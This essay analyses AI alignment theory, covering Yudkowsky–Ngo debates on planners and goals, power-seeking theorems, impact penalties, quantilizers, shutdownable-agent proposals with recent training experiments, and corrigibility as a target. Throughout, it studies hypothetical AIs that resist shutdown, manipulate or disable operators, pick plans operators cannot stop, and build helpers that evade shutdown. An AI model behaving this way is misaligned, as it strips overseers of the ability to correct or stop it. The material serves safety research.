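One commenter on Yudkowsky's arguments hoped to get a plan for a pivotal act without building an agent. A future language model would generate thousands of high-level plans for melting the world's GPUs, rate them for feasibility, break the better ones into steps and rate the steps. The commenter asked which part of this requires a goal. Someone replied that a model that only predicts text would be bad at rating new kinds of engineering, and that the necessary discoveries would take goal-directed investigation.

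But the procedure is itself a search, because it generates many plans and keeps the ones with the best ratings. With a few thousand candidates it may be a weak search, but it is unclear why none of the plans good enough to be useful would be dangerous. The procedure might avoid using a planner that prefers the result. The commenter thought it mattered most whether the process that wrote the plans was trying to deceive people. If it wasn't, people could ask it whether each plan was safe. That would help, but even an honest answer is little use if the model can't predict the plan's effects.

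In 2021, Yudkowsky doubted that the first AGI would look much like GPT-3, the leading language model of the time. He expected something more like MuZero, a game-playing program that searches further ahead when it has more computing power. Developers have since built language models that reason longer before answering and trained them by rewarding correct final results. The commenter's plain text predictor therefore no longer resembles what developers would use for this job.

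### The outcome pump

Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, that searches for outcomes without having a mind. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If its owner specifies heads and flips a coin, the coin comes up heads, even though the pump doesn't understand coins or prefer heads.

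Suppose a fire has trapped the owner's elderly mother in a building, and the owner can't get in to help her. The owner sets the pump so that a reset becomes less likely the further she is from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, which increases the distance. To rule out futures that the owner would regret, the pump also has a regret button, and it almost always resets a future in which the owner presses it. But as the owner reaches for the button, a burning beam crushes them. The pump treats a future in which the owner can't press the button the same as one in which they don't want to.

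The gas explosion happens because the owner left something out of the wish. The beam seems more relevant to limited AI, because in that case the safety device itself selects for futures in which nobody can use it. An off switch might have the same effect on an AI's plans if the AI scored those plans by whether anyone pressed the switch.

Yudkowsky told Ngo that he used to ask people to think of a paperclip maximiser (an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips) as a malfunctioning time machine. Its outputs are whatever will lead to more paperclips. If killing the programmers would lead to more paperclips, that is a fact about the world, and a strong enough search can find it, whatever method it uses. He worked out the idea while writing an unpublished story about a self-consistent time loop, which killed the people who built the time machine because they would otherwise have prevented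 the loop.

A real AI would be weaker than the pump, because the pump in effect selects from all possible futures and no AI can do that. Yudkowsky notes that a time machine could in effect buy winning lottery tickets, whereas a superintelligence would have to rig the lottery. He uses the comparison to set a lower bound, arguing that if people can see a way to make a million paperclips, they should expect a much more capable maximiser to make at least a million. The comparison supports the claim that a sufficiently strong search is dangerous whatever runs it. But an AI might be able to design molecular machines long before its search was strong enough to find every useful way of disabling its operators.

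### Can people make the plan safe by carrying it out themselves?

Ngo asked about a system that only writes plans for people to look at. Yudkowsky replied that if a superintelligence designs nanomachines, it makes no obvious difference whether it sends the DNA sequences straight to a laboratory or a person reads them and types them into an email. The person doesn't understand the sequences well enough to remove anything dangerous.

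A plan can be dangerous even if the AI that chose it has no ill will towards anyone and never takes an action of its own. Suppose the operators ask for a plan to melt the world's GPUs, and the AI picks the one most likely to succeed if they start to follow it. Some plans would fail because the operators get frightened halfway through and stop. A plan is more likely to succeed if they can't stop, or if nothing looks frightening until it is too late, so the AI may pick a plan like that. The operators would then bring about the bad result by following the instructions.

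Ngo then asked why a planner couldn't choose plans without aiming at outcomes, just as the visual cortex recognises objects without aiming at outcomes. Yudkowsky compared this to asking for water that isn't wet. He argued that a plan is a path to a result, and that someone who didn't care which result they got could lie on the ground and twitch at random. This seems right about plans, but it doesn't settle what the planner prefers.

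Ngo then addressed that question by proposing a planner for imaginary situations. People would describe a situation, and the planner would produce a plan that would work there, without trying to bring about anything in the real world. Yudkowsky accepted that this was a coherent design and that it might be noticeably less dangerous, but he warned that training an AI on imaginary situations might not produce one that cares only about imaginary situations. He also warned that a plan that would kill its readers or corrupt their minds in the imaginary case might do the same in the real one. Finally, he argued that to get a pivotal act out of the planner, somebody would have to give it the real world as its imaginary situation, and it would then be planning for the real world even though nothing inside it had changed.

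Nate Soares of MIRI, who moderated the conversations, pointed out that some readers would still see a difference between describing a plan and executing it. Yudkowsky agreed that there is a difference, but added that such a planner is only one line of code away from a system that carries out its own plans, and is therefore likely to be dangerous in many of the same ways. How easily the planner could be converted seems most worrying if it leaks or a careless group builds another one. It is weaker evidence of danger from a project that keeps its planner secure and never adds the line.

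Ngo also wondered whether training could produce a planner that spent 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. He thought this might be easier if the planner could output only short, general plans. Yudkowsky replied that a system that spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators is lethal, and that the share would have to be so small that the system never finished the thought. He also doubted that an AI would separate helpful planning from manipulation the way people do, since both are ways of reaching a result.

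### Why a strong search might favour power

The alignment researcher Alex Turner and his colleagues proved a version of the last step for a simplified setting. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. One leads to a single final state, and the other leads to a room from which the agent can reach any of three others. Each of the four final states has a reward drawn at random from the same distribution. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so an agent that cares only about where it ends up will choose the room with probability 3/4. If the room led to 999 final states, the probability would be 99.9%.

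Being shut down is a little like taking the door that leads to only one final state. For most rewards chosen in this way, a far-sighted agent does better by keeping its options open, even if it has no special liking for power. But developers don't choose rewards at random, and an agent that got its highest reward for shutting down would shut down. So the theorem is best read as describing a pressure designers would have to counteract.

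Chess programs seem to be a counterexample. They have been superhuman for years, yet they don't close other programs on the computer to get more memory. The usual explanation is that they search only over chess moves. A learning program might still acquire such a habit indirectly, though this is speculative. If it used so much memory early in a game that the operating system closed other programs to make room, and its play then improved, training could reinforce the habit even if the program had no representation of other programs. An AI that plans a pivotal act would in any case have to search among actions in the real world, which includes its operators.

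Yudkowsky and Ngo disagreed about how much of the real world an AI planning a pivotal act would need to consider. Yudkowsky thought it was possible for an AI to design molecular machines the way a beaver builds dams, with many specialised abilities and no general ability to learn. He counted something like this among the more plausible miracles that might save people, but he didn't expect it by default. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without being a general planner, but Yudkowsky doubted that designing protein factories, which would then build other machines, was the same kind of problem.

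Ngo argued that humans seek power largely because of how they evolved. Their ancestors lived in harsh environments and in societies that rewarded power. Their genes also passed on little knowledge, so each generation had to relearn almost everything. He thought that training an AI on mathematics or science would reward power-seeking much less. He suggested comparing how much a nanoengineering AI would gain from starting to model people with how much it would gain from getting better at engineering. Yudkowsky replied that humans didn't evolve to build nuclear power plants, but the abilities that helped them make stone tools and outwit their rivals turned out to be general enough for building reactors too.

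Yudkowsky and Ngo each suspected that the other was misled by ignorance. Yudkowsky argued that people who don't know what two abilities have in common will think they are easier to separate than they are. Ngo answered that people who don't know how abilities work also tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and gave the example of someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears and assumed that any thinking being must both see and hear. The broad range of abilities in recent AI models supports Yudkowsky on this point, but an AI can know a lot about people without preferring to have power over them.

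### What coherence theorems prove

Some people have hoped to use mathematics to settle what an advanced AI will prefer. The best-known result is the expected-utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It applies to any agent that can compare any two gambles, has no circular preferences, and meets two further conditions on how it treats probabilities. For such an agent, we can give each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility, weighted by probability.

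For example, suppose somebody's utilities are 1 for a day at the beach, 0.6 for a walk and 0 for staying at home. They would rather have the walk than an even chance of beach or home, because that gamble has an expected utility of only 0.5. If the chance of the beach rose to 70%, they would take the gamble. The theorem takes these preferences as given and shows how to summarise them.

According to coherence arguments, agents who break such rules do worse by their own standards. *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, a 2021 essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, repeats Yudkowsky's example of a restaurant customer who pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap it back, and so on. If the customer cares which pizza they end up with, they are wasting their money. Yudkowsky told Ngo that, similarly, minds that become good at difficult tasks need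 their thoughts to stop working against one another. He expects many different routes to lead to the same kind of coherence.

The researcher Rohin Shah objected that the theorems don't show that an AI will have goals in the ordinary sense. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a utility function that gives it 1 point at each moment for doing what it in fact does, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 points for doing anything else. A function like this can be defined for any behaviour, so AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* concludes that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directed behaviour. Byrnes makes the same point about the restaurant customer, who may not care about pizza and may think it worth two cents to make the waiter run back and forth.

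Shah's objection seems logically decisive if utilities can apply to whole histories, including the AI's own actions, and not just to how the world ends up. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts that the argument is technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One possible connection is simplicity. The twitching robot's utility function only restates its behaviour, so it can't help predict what the robot will do in a new situation. If "wants to win at chess" predicts thousands of moves that nobody has seen before, that goal helps explain the behaviour.

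Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah. She calls an agent goal-directed if it consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Coherence might push an agent towards such behaviour without guaranteeing it. An AI that cares about some outcomes will do worse by its own standards whenever its other habits get in the way, so it has a reason to change those habits. The twitching robot has no such reason, because it doesn't care about any outcome.

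Defenders of Yudkowsky's argument also say that Shah's construction leaves out how developers train AIs. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for what its actions achieve. A system that went round in circles, paying a cent each time, would usually score badly, and training would select against it even if one could describe it as wanting to go in circles. This is a good reason to expect some preference for outcomes, and Shah thinks people are likely to build goal-directed agents. But the reason comes from how AIs are trained, and the theorem adds little to it. If designers could train an AI in another way, it might have other preferences.

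### Preferences about more than the future

Byrnes thinks that an AI could plan well and still have preferences about more than future states. A preference about future states ranks plans by what the world will be like once they are finished. Many human preferences also depend on what happens along the way. For example, someone who wants to go to a football match cares about getting there and watching it, not just about having been to one.

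He sketches an AI that gives each plan two scores. One measures how well the plan fits the idea that there will eventually be many paperclips, and the other how well it fits the idea that people will remain in control. The word "remain" matters because an AI could satisfy a preference about the final state by disempowering people now and handing power back much later.

Byrnes suggests combining the scores by a weighted average or "something more complicated". A weighted average could fail if the score for success has no upper limit, because a stronger search can find plans that score high enough to outweigh a fixed penalty for losing control. Suppose one plan scores 6 for paperclips and 9 for control, and another scores 10 and 0. With equal weights, the averages are 7.5 and 5, so the AI chooses the first plan and keeps people in control. But if a stronger search finds a plan that scores 1,000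 for paperclips and 0 for control, its average is 500 and the AI takes over. A rule that rejects every plan below a certain control score would avoid this failure. It would still depend on the AI recognising loss of control in situations that nobody had foreseen, which Byrnes calls a hard and open problem.

A commenter on the essay raised a further difficulty. Suppose an AI prefers histories in which it turns off if somebody presses the off switch. It can satisfy this preference by making sure that nobody presses the switch. The operators want their decision to cause the shutdown, and they want the AI not to interfere with that decision. Specifying this requires describing what would happen if they chose differently, which is harder than listing good and bad histories.

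Ngo had also suggested that if developers rewarded an AI for obedience on a large amount of data, it might come to value obedience about as strongly as people value survival. Yudkowsky asked whether he meant as strongly as people value maximising their genetic fitness. Evolution selected for fitness and produced creatures who care about things that used to go along with it, such as food and sex, and he expected training to go wrong in the same way. Ngo replied that people's ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could hardly have made them value it directly. An AI trained on human writing would have a concept of obedience, which seems to be an advantage, though it doesn't guarantee that training would make the AI value obedience.

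Byrnes later qualified his essay, writing that there are very good reasons to expect powerful AGIs to act on preferences about the distant future. He also criticised people who hope to build an AGI that never does. He therefore accepts much of Yudkowsky's argument, and disputes only the claim that the AI can have no other preferences.

### Wanting in the behavioural sense

Soares's 2023 essay *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* defines wanting by behaviour, to try to avoid the question of what happens inside an AI. An AI wants an outcome in this sense if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He thinks this is more or less the same as being good at long, difficult tasks. A large engineering project runs into unexpected problems, and an AI that finishes it must keep finding new ways to reach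 the same end.

This partly answers Ngo's proposal for a planner with no stake in the result. If the planner writes one plan and stops, it needn't want anything in Soares's sense. But a first plan for something as new as a pivotal act would probably fail somewhere. Somebody would have to tell the planner what went wrong and ask for another plan, perhaps thousands of times. The people and the planner together would then keep returning to the same goal. If the operators automated the exchange, the planner would do this on its own.

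Yudkowsky and Soares returned to this kind of wanting in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *jdp reviews iabied*, the reviewer jdp says the third chapter is devoted entirely to advocating a behaviourist definition of "want". He found this an odd way to argue for something urgent, although most of his complaints are about the book's presentation. In *unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the book relies on vague theoretical arguments illustrated by parables instead of evidence. They have an interest in the matter, since they run an AI company and are replying to people who say its work will destroy the world, but one can still ask what evidence would count against the claim about wanting.

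Soares defines wanting so that an AI that reaches its target despite many obstacles wants that target. This leaves very little that could be false, except claims about which obstacles the AI will overcome. A builder may work around bad weather, late deliveries and a broken crane, and still stop work when the client cancels the bridge. In one sense the client is just another obstacle to finishing the bridge, but good builders don't treat clients that way. Skill at long tasks doesn't by itself tell us whether an AI would make the same distinction. Its training would have to teach it that an instruction to stop is different from a broken crane, and operators would have to find out whether it had learned this.

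### How much the argument establishes

The argument does establish that a plan for a pivotal act must aim at a result. This is close to true by definition, since a plan that didn't reliably lead to the required result would be useless. It still matters, because it means people can't make a plan harmless by carrying it out themselves or by calling its author a tool.

The argument makes it likely, but doesn't prove, that the planner will prefer the result. Yudkowsky granted that a planner for imaginary situations was a coherent design. The best reason to expect a preference is that developers reward AIs for results and long projects need systems that keep trying after their first attempts fail. How likely such a preference is depends on the training method and on how much of the work people are willing to do themselves.

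It gives much less support to the claim that the planner will care about results beyond its task. Neither persistence on a task nor a coherence theorem shows this. To establish it, one would need to know how training on many tasks affects an AI's preferences. Yudkowsky's comparison with evolution is a reason to worry that such training would produce aims nobody intended, but we can't infer from it what those aims would be or how far into the future they would extend.

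However, an AI can be dangerous without caring about anything beyond its task. Suppose it wants only to melt the GPUs and then stop. Its operators might change their minds before it finishes, so it has a reason to prevent them from interfering until then. Decision theorists have also proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to remain unpressed will try to keep it unpressed, and that the more patient the agent is, the more it will give up now to keep the button unpressed later. A pivotal act may take months and need a patient agent, and one successful act of resistance would be enough to end the operators' control permanently.

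## Can an AI that pursues a goal be kept to one bounded task?

An AI that cares only about melting GPUs may still fight its operators until the last GPU has melted. Some designers accept that a capable AI will pursue goals like this, and have tried to limit how much it changes the world, how hard it searches for a plan, and what it will do to keep running.

An AI with a small goal won't necessarily limit its effort. Suppose an AI scores 1 if a particular car is pink and 0 if it isn't. Once it has painted the car, it may be 99.9% sure that the car is pink. A second coat of paint would make it a little surer, as would a camera to watch the car, or control over everyone who might repaint it. The score can't exceed 1, but the AI can always make a score of 1 slightly more likely. Its designers could tell it to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. It then wouldn't need the extra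 precautions, but it could still choose a plan that included them. Arbital lists low impact and mild optimisation among the open problems in building a task-directed AI.

### Penalising side effects

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a robot that kicks a credit card under a fridge while crossing a room, because nobody thought to penalise kicking credit cards. Designers can't list every such accident in advance. Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, instead penalises an AI for changing how well it could achieve other goals. The designers pick some auxiliary goals, and the AI chooses the action *a* in situation *s* that gets the highest value of:

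R(s, a) − λ × average of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

R is the ordinary reward for the task. Qᵢ measures how well the AI could do at auxiliary goal *i* after either taking the action or doing nothing. λ sets how much the penalty matters. Since the units for scoring a goal are arbitrary, designers also divide the penalty by a scaling factor.

Suppose a factory robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering a box by a short route that spills some paint, or 0.8 for a longer, clean route. Its auxiliary goals are keeping the floor clean and stacking crates. The spill lowers the score it could get for cleanliness from 10 to 2 and doesn't change the score it could get for stacking crates, so the average change is 4. Multiplying this by λ = 0.5 gives a penalty of 2, which makes the short route worth −1. The robot therefore takes the long route, even though its reward includes no explicit penalty for spilling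 paint.

The penalty applies to gains as well as losses. If the robot picked up a master key on its way, it could do better at many goals, so the penalty would rise. The method therefore discourages an AI from gathering power as well as from breaking things.

Turner found that in gridworlds (simple simulated worlds made of squares) the method produced cautious but effective behaviour even when he generated the auxiliary goals at random. This is surprising because random goals contain no information about what the designers want. The method probably works because very different goals depend on many of the same things, so an AI that stays able to pursue one of them usually stays able to pursue others. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) extended the result to larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live and die by fixed rules. The agent needed only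 one random auxiliary goal to avoid many side effects and still finish its task.

These are good results for simulated worlds, but they don't guarantee safety. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that the original method gives designers no principled way to choose λ for a desired level of safety and no formal limit on how often the AI will do something unacceptable. The method also requires them to compute how well the AI could do at each auxiliary goal, which is hard outside a small world. Turner says he does not have an approach that reliably prevents AIs from seeking power.

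### Exempting the change that the operators want

A pivotal act is like a very large side effect, except that it is intended. Melting the world's GPUs would change how well an AI could achieve almost any goal that involves computers. To melt them, the AI would first have to acquire machines that could serve many other purposes. The penalty would therefore apply to both the act and the preparations for it.

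The comparison with doing nothing makes this worse. Suppose that if the AI does nothing, a rival's misaligned AI will destroy everything within a year, including the first AI. The first AI's ability to achieve any long-term goal is then close to zero. If it prevents the catastrophe, that ability stays high, and a farsighted AI would receive a large penalty for the difference, which grows the more thoroughly the act succeeds.

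The designers could lower λ until the act was worth doing, but this would also reduce the penalty for unwanted effects. Suppose success is worth 1 and the act causes an average change of 1,000. With λ at 0.0005, the penalty is 0.5. A careful plan with an 80% chance of success is worth 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. A careless plan has a 90% chance of success but also wrecks hospital computers, which adds 100 to the average change. It is worth 0.9 − 0.55 = 0.35, so the AI chooses the careless plan. A penalty small enough to permit the act may be too small to discourage many lesser disasters.

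The other possibility is to exempt the intended change. The AI could compare each action with a world in which the GPUs have melted and everything else is normal, rather than with doing nothing. But somebody has to describe that world. Hospitals, banks and weather forecasters use GPUs too, and melting them would directly cause some harm to these users. People will also try to build new chips. If the exemption covers whatever is necessary to keep the GPUs melted, it may cover force against those people. If it covers only the melting, the AI has a reason to suppress the consequences, for example by hiding what happened so that nobody behaves differently. An AI that cured a patient under such a rule might try to ensure that the patient's extra years made no difference to anyone.

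In the discussion under Arbital's article on task-directed AI, Yudkowsky suggests a looser requirement, that the AI avoid unnecessary effects and tell its operators about any large ones it still expects, so that they can check them. Such an AI could make a burrito without predicting what people would think of the long-term impact of AI burrito-making on society. But he warns that a naive version could lead the AI to rearrange the whole universe to minimise its measured impact.

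His suggestion seems sensible for burritos, where the list of large effects should be empty and any entry is a warning. For a pivotal act, the list would be very long. The operators would want some of the effects on it and would have to judge the rest one by one, including effects of technology they don't understand. The method might still help with parts of the work that should have no large effects, such as designing a component, but the operators can't use it to decide which large change to the world is the right one.

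### Choosing a good plan instead of the best one

Another way to limit an AI is to make it search less hard. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced a design by Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow there, for an AI that she called a quantilizer. The announcement gives the example of an AI tasked with making money on the stock market, without regard to whether it crashes the market. The most profitable plan may cause a crash, and a maximiser would choose that plan unless its designers had forbidden it.

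A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that its operators trust, such as what human traders do in a similar position. It ranks those actions by their expected performance on the task and keeps the best fraction, *q*. It then picks one at random, weighted by how common each was in the original distribution. If *q* is 0.01, it picks from the best 1% of what traders do.

Throwing away 99% of the distribution makes each remaining action 100 times as likely. In general, no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was. So for any cost that is never negative:

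expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the trusted distribution

This result is attractive because nobody needs to specify the harm. Even if the operators forget about market crashes, the bound still applies to crashes as long as traders rarely cause them.

Suppose *q* is 0.01 and the trusted distribution has an expected cost of one in a million. To keep things simple, let a catastrophe cost 1 and everything else cost 0, so that one trusted action in a million is catastrophic. The bound is then:

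100 × 0.000001 = 0.0001

So the chance of catastrophe is at most one in 10,000, and it is that high only if every catastrophic action ranks in the top 1%. Many people would accept that risk for a single use of an AI that outperforms 99% of traders.

Now suppose the operators want a pivotal act, and a plan that would work turns up once in a billion samples from the trusted distribution. With *q* at 0.01, the quantilizer will pick such a plan at most once in ten million tries. To get one reliably, the operators must reduce *q* to about one in a billion, and the bound becomes:

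1,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1,000

A probability can't be more than 1, so this bound guarantees nothing. Running the first version ten million times doesn't help, because the bound on the expected number of catastrophes is then ten million times 0.0001, which is again 1,000. To bring the bound back down to one in 10,000, the operators would need a trusted distribution that produced a catastrophe only once in ten trillion samples, making catastrophic plans 10,000 times rarer than successful ones.

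An empty guarantee doesn't mean disaster is likely. If the plans came from careful people, the best one in a billion might be both brilliant and safe. But the operators would be relying on the quality of those people's rarest ideas and on the AI's ranking of them, with no mathematical guarantee to protect them from a mistake in either. It is also unclear where the distribution of plans would come from, since nobody has performed a pivotal act and there are no demonstrations to copy. A model that imitates people could generate a billion plans, but its rarest outputs would probably be the least like what a person would write.

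Dividing the plan into steps helps only with some kinds of work. Nine successive steps with *q* at 0.1 select as strongly as one step with *q* at one in a billion, since 0.1 to the ninth power is one in a billion. If the danger lies in how the steps combine, the guarantee is as useless as before. But if each step can do harm only on its own, and people can stop and check after each one, the expected harm from each step rises at most tenfold. Replacing large amounts of insecure software is closer to this second case, so a quantilizer might suit a project that needs a lot of competent labour. It seems much less suitable for inventing molecular machines.

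### Preferences that leave out the time of shutdown

Some designs don't restrict the AI's plans but try to ensure that people can stop it. This is hard if the AI has ordinary preferences. Suppose an AI values a short run and a long run equally, so it has no reason to care when somebody shuts it down. If the long run would then produce one more paperclip, the AI prefers it and may resist shutdown. If the short run improves instead, the AI may try to shut itself down. To prevent both, designers would have to make the two runs exactly equal in value in every situation.

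One early proposal adds a correction to the AI's utility that keeps the two sides equal. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, objects that such an AI behaves as if nobody will ever shut it down. It would have no reason to keep its off switch in working order, and it would make long-term investments even if it was about to be switched off. Thornley, a philosopher, proposes a different kind of preference. He calls each possible life of an AI, from its start to its shutdown, a trajectory. The AI should have:

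- preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length
- no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths

"Prefers" here describes only behaviour. An AI prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. The AI might prefer making five paperclips in an hour to making four in an hour, but have no preference between either of these and making a million in a week.

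Such an AI sounds as if it would toss a coin over whether to resist shutdown. Thornley replies that in the real world, a competent AI never chooses between definite lengths. Each action leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. In his example, an AI that cares about paperclips can allow shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting it:

| | If it runs for one step | If it runs for two steps | Average |
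|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An AI that maximises the average across the two possible shutdown times resists shutdown. Thornley's AI compares the options separately for each time, and allowing shutdown is better in both cases. Resisting would only shift probability from one time to the other, and the AI has no preference between them. Somebody who likes five flavours of ice cream equally won't bribe the seller to rig a wheel that picks the flavour, and Thornley expects a competent AI to refuse such bargains for the same reason. He proves that an AI with these preferences will never accept a loss to change when it is shut down, provided it meets a few other conditions he considers plausible.

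In a stronger version, the AI adds up an action's value over every possible length of its run and ignores how likely the action makes each length. This allows it to invest. Suppose it can earn its user either $1 now or, if it is still running, $3 later. Over a short run and a long run, the first option is worth 1 + 1 = 2 and the second is worth 0 + 3 = 3, so the AI chooses the second. It behaves like a person who is certain that they can't affect when they will die, though it doesn't have to believe anything false.

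### Experiments since 2024

Thornley's proposal has the advantage that researchers can train AIs to follow it. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, did this with simple agents that collect coins in a gridworld, where pressing a button delays shutdown. The agent plays the same world many times without remembering earlier rounds, and its reward for a coin is:

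λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here *c* is the value of the coin and *m* is the most the agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose. The other factor, in which λ is a constant below 1, discourages repetition. In that factor, *i* is the number of the round, *k* is the number of lengths to choose from, and *a* is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length. If λ is 0.9 and there are two lengths, an agent that repeats its first choice in the second round gets about 95% of the basic reward, while one that switches gets about 105%. Since the agent can't remember what it did before, its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as possible.

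Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks with this reward on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 new ones. In the new worlds, the agents chose between lengths fairly randomly. Depending on the training algorithm, they collected 11% or 18% more of the coins available in the time they chose than agents trained with an ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues suspect that the randomness kept their agents from memorising the training worlds.

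A LessWrong post on the project, also titled *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports experiments on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained each model on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts that offered a good and a bad option for both a short run and a long run. Qwen's probability of choosing a long run fell from 99.5% before training to 49% afterwards, and the trained model almost never chose a bad run of either length.

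The more important test used 500 prompts of a kind that the models had not trained on. In each, the model could accept a lower score at every possible run length in exchange for a better chance of a long run, much as in Thornley's paperclip example. Training reduced the average probability of this choice from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. For Qwen, this choice was the most likely answer on 59% of prompts before training and about 1% after. For Llama, it fell from 53% to zero.

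These figures support the prediction that training on definite lengths affects how a model handles uncertain ones. But 30% would be an alarming rate for a safety device, even if a model that always gave its most likely answer would do much better. In a control test, influencing shutdown raised the score at every length, so Thornley's theory allows an AI to do it. Qwen favoured it there, but Llama remained reluctant, which suggests that Llama had partly learned to avoid anything that affects shutdown. In an earlier version of the experiment, prompts told a smaller Llama model that it could influence a human overseer, and training reduced how often it chose to from 91% to 47%. All of these models only answered questions about shutdown and had no means of preventing it. The researchers plan to test agents that operate computers.

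### What same-length preferences cost

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that these preferences make AIs much less useful. He considers a gridworld in which a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button, and the agent can reach more coins in five steps. Thornley's agent presses the button half the time, however many coins the longer run offers, so there is no upper limit on the coins it can miss. Thorstad compares the agent to someone who doesn't pay tax on the grounds that, whether or not they go to jail, they would be richer for not paying.

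Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one, because it only covers how well an agent used the time it chose. Thornley would presumably answer that AIs in the real world don't face choices between definite lengths and so won't choose between them at random. That addresses the randomness, but his AI would still refuse to spend a minute on getting an extra week of operation, even if its operators would have welcomed the week. A commenter on *The shutdown problem*, an earlier presentation of the proposal, guesses without much confidence that any absolute constraint of this kind would be crippling.

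Thornley accepts a related drawback: his AI can be reckless. For example, it might be able to either earn $1 legally or steal $2, but if it steals, it will probably be shut down before it can earn another $100. Stealing is better by $1 whether shutdown comes early or late, so the AI steals. Thornley replies that people can then shut it down and retrain it to care about the law. Designers need to get only the same-length preferences right on the first attempt, and can correct everything else by trial and error.

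Thorstad also doubts that designers need to accept such a drawback. He argues that the theorems about shutdown leave out what an AI learns from being asked to stop. For an AI that cares at all about what people want, an emphatic request is strong evidence that something terrible will happen if it continues. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the theorems as proof that AIs will resist shutdown. But Thornley means his proposal as a last line of defence in case attempts to make an AI care about people's wishes fail. Whether the proposal is worth the drawback depends on how likely that failure is, and Thorstad is right that the theorems don't establish this.

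### Stopping an AI in the middle of a pivotal act

Thornley's reply about recklessness is much weaker for a pivotal act. Even if the AI doesn't resist shutdown, shutting it down limits the damage only while most of the damage is still to come. Operators can pay back $2 that an AI steals. But if the AI releases self-copying machines with a design flaw, the machines will keep copying themselves even after the operators shut it down.

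Who can send the shutdown signal also matters. Thornley defines shutdown as the arrival of a particular signal, so that his AI will still try to avoid other dangers, such as being run over by a car. An AI carrying out a pivotal act would have enemies, and it could defend itself against their missiles. But if they stole or forged the signal to shut it down, it would have no reason to use any resources to stop them. The operators would have to guard the signal themselves, against opponents who might have a capable AI of their own.

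Thornley also discusses several gaps in the proof. An AI might build a factory on top of its only off switch because that was the most convenient place. He thinks having several switches would easily prevent this. An AI might also take surviving an attempted shutdown as evidence of its own power, which could give it a reason to resist. Thornley answers that surviving with very little effort would be even better evidence, so the AI would choose whatever form of resistance took the least effort and would have no reason to care whether it worked.

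A third gap seems more serious for a pivotal act. Suppose an AI will soon learn whether its prospects are good or bad, and it can build a robot now that will prevent shutdown only if the news is good. The robot makes the long runs better on average, because more of them are runs with good prospects. The AI may therefore spend resources on building it, even though it would never resist shutdown after the news arrived. Thornley expects such commitments to take a lot of resources and to be rare. But an AI that can melt the world's GPUs is very good at building machines that act later without further instructions, so it might need few resources to make them.

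Similar doubts apply to any AIs it builds. A comment under *Towards shutdownable agents* concedes that same-length preferences do not by themselves prevent an AI from making helpers that resist shutdown. Exact copies would share its preferences, and a copy would be hard to change without damaging its abilities. The AI also wouldn't give up anything to hide what it was doing, so people might notice in time. These are good reasons to think the problem is manageable with AIs that write software or run a business, but they are less reassuring if the helpers are too small to see.

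### Making correction the only aim

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed in 2024 that an AI should have corrigibility as its only target. Its one aim would be to keep its operators able to understand, correct and stop it, and it would cure cancer only because they had asked it to. Most designs instead give an AI some task and add corrigibility as a restriction, so the AI can always gain something by getting round the restriction. Harms hopes that such an AI, even if only roughly corrigible, would point out its remaining faults and let people fix them, so that small errors in training would shrink over time.

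The hope that an AI will report its own errors depends on the kind of error. An AI that knows it is overconfident can say so. But if it has learned a slightly wrong idea of what correction is, or of who its operators are, it may see nothing to report. Suppose it counts a person as in control whenever that person says yes. It could then meet that standard by learning how to get its operators to agree, and it would sincerely report success.

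*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) sets out ways to train an AI with this aim. Researchers could reward it in simulations using a mathematical measure of corrigibility, or have people rate how well it defers to its users and empowers them. They could also give it a written constitution concerned only with corrigibility, and have testers try to provoke it into resisting correction. Most of these methods adapt techniques that AI developers already use, so they raise the usual doubt about whether good behaviour in training would carry over to a situation as unusual as a pivotal act.

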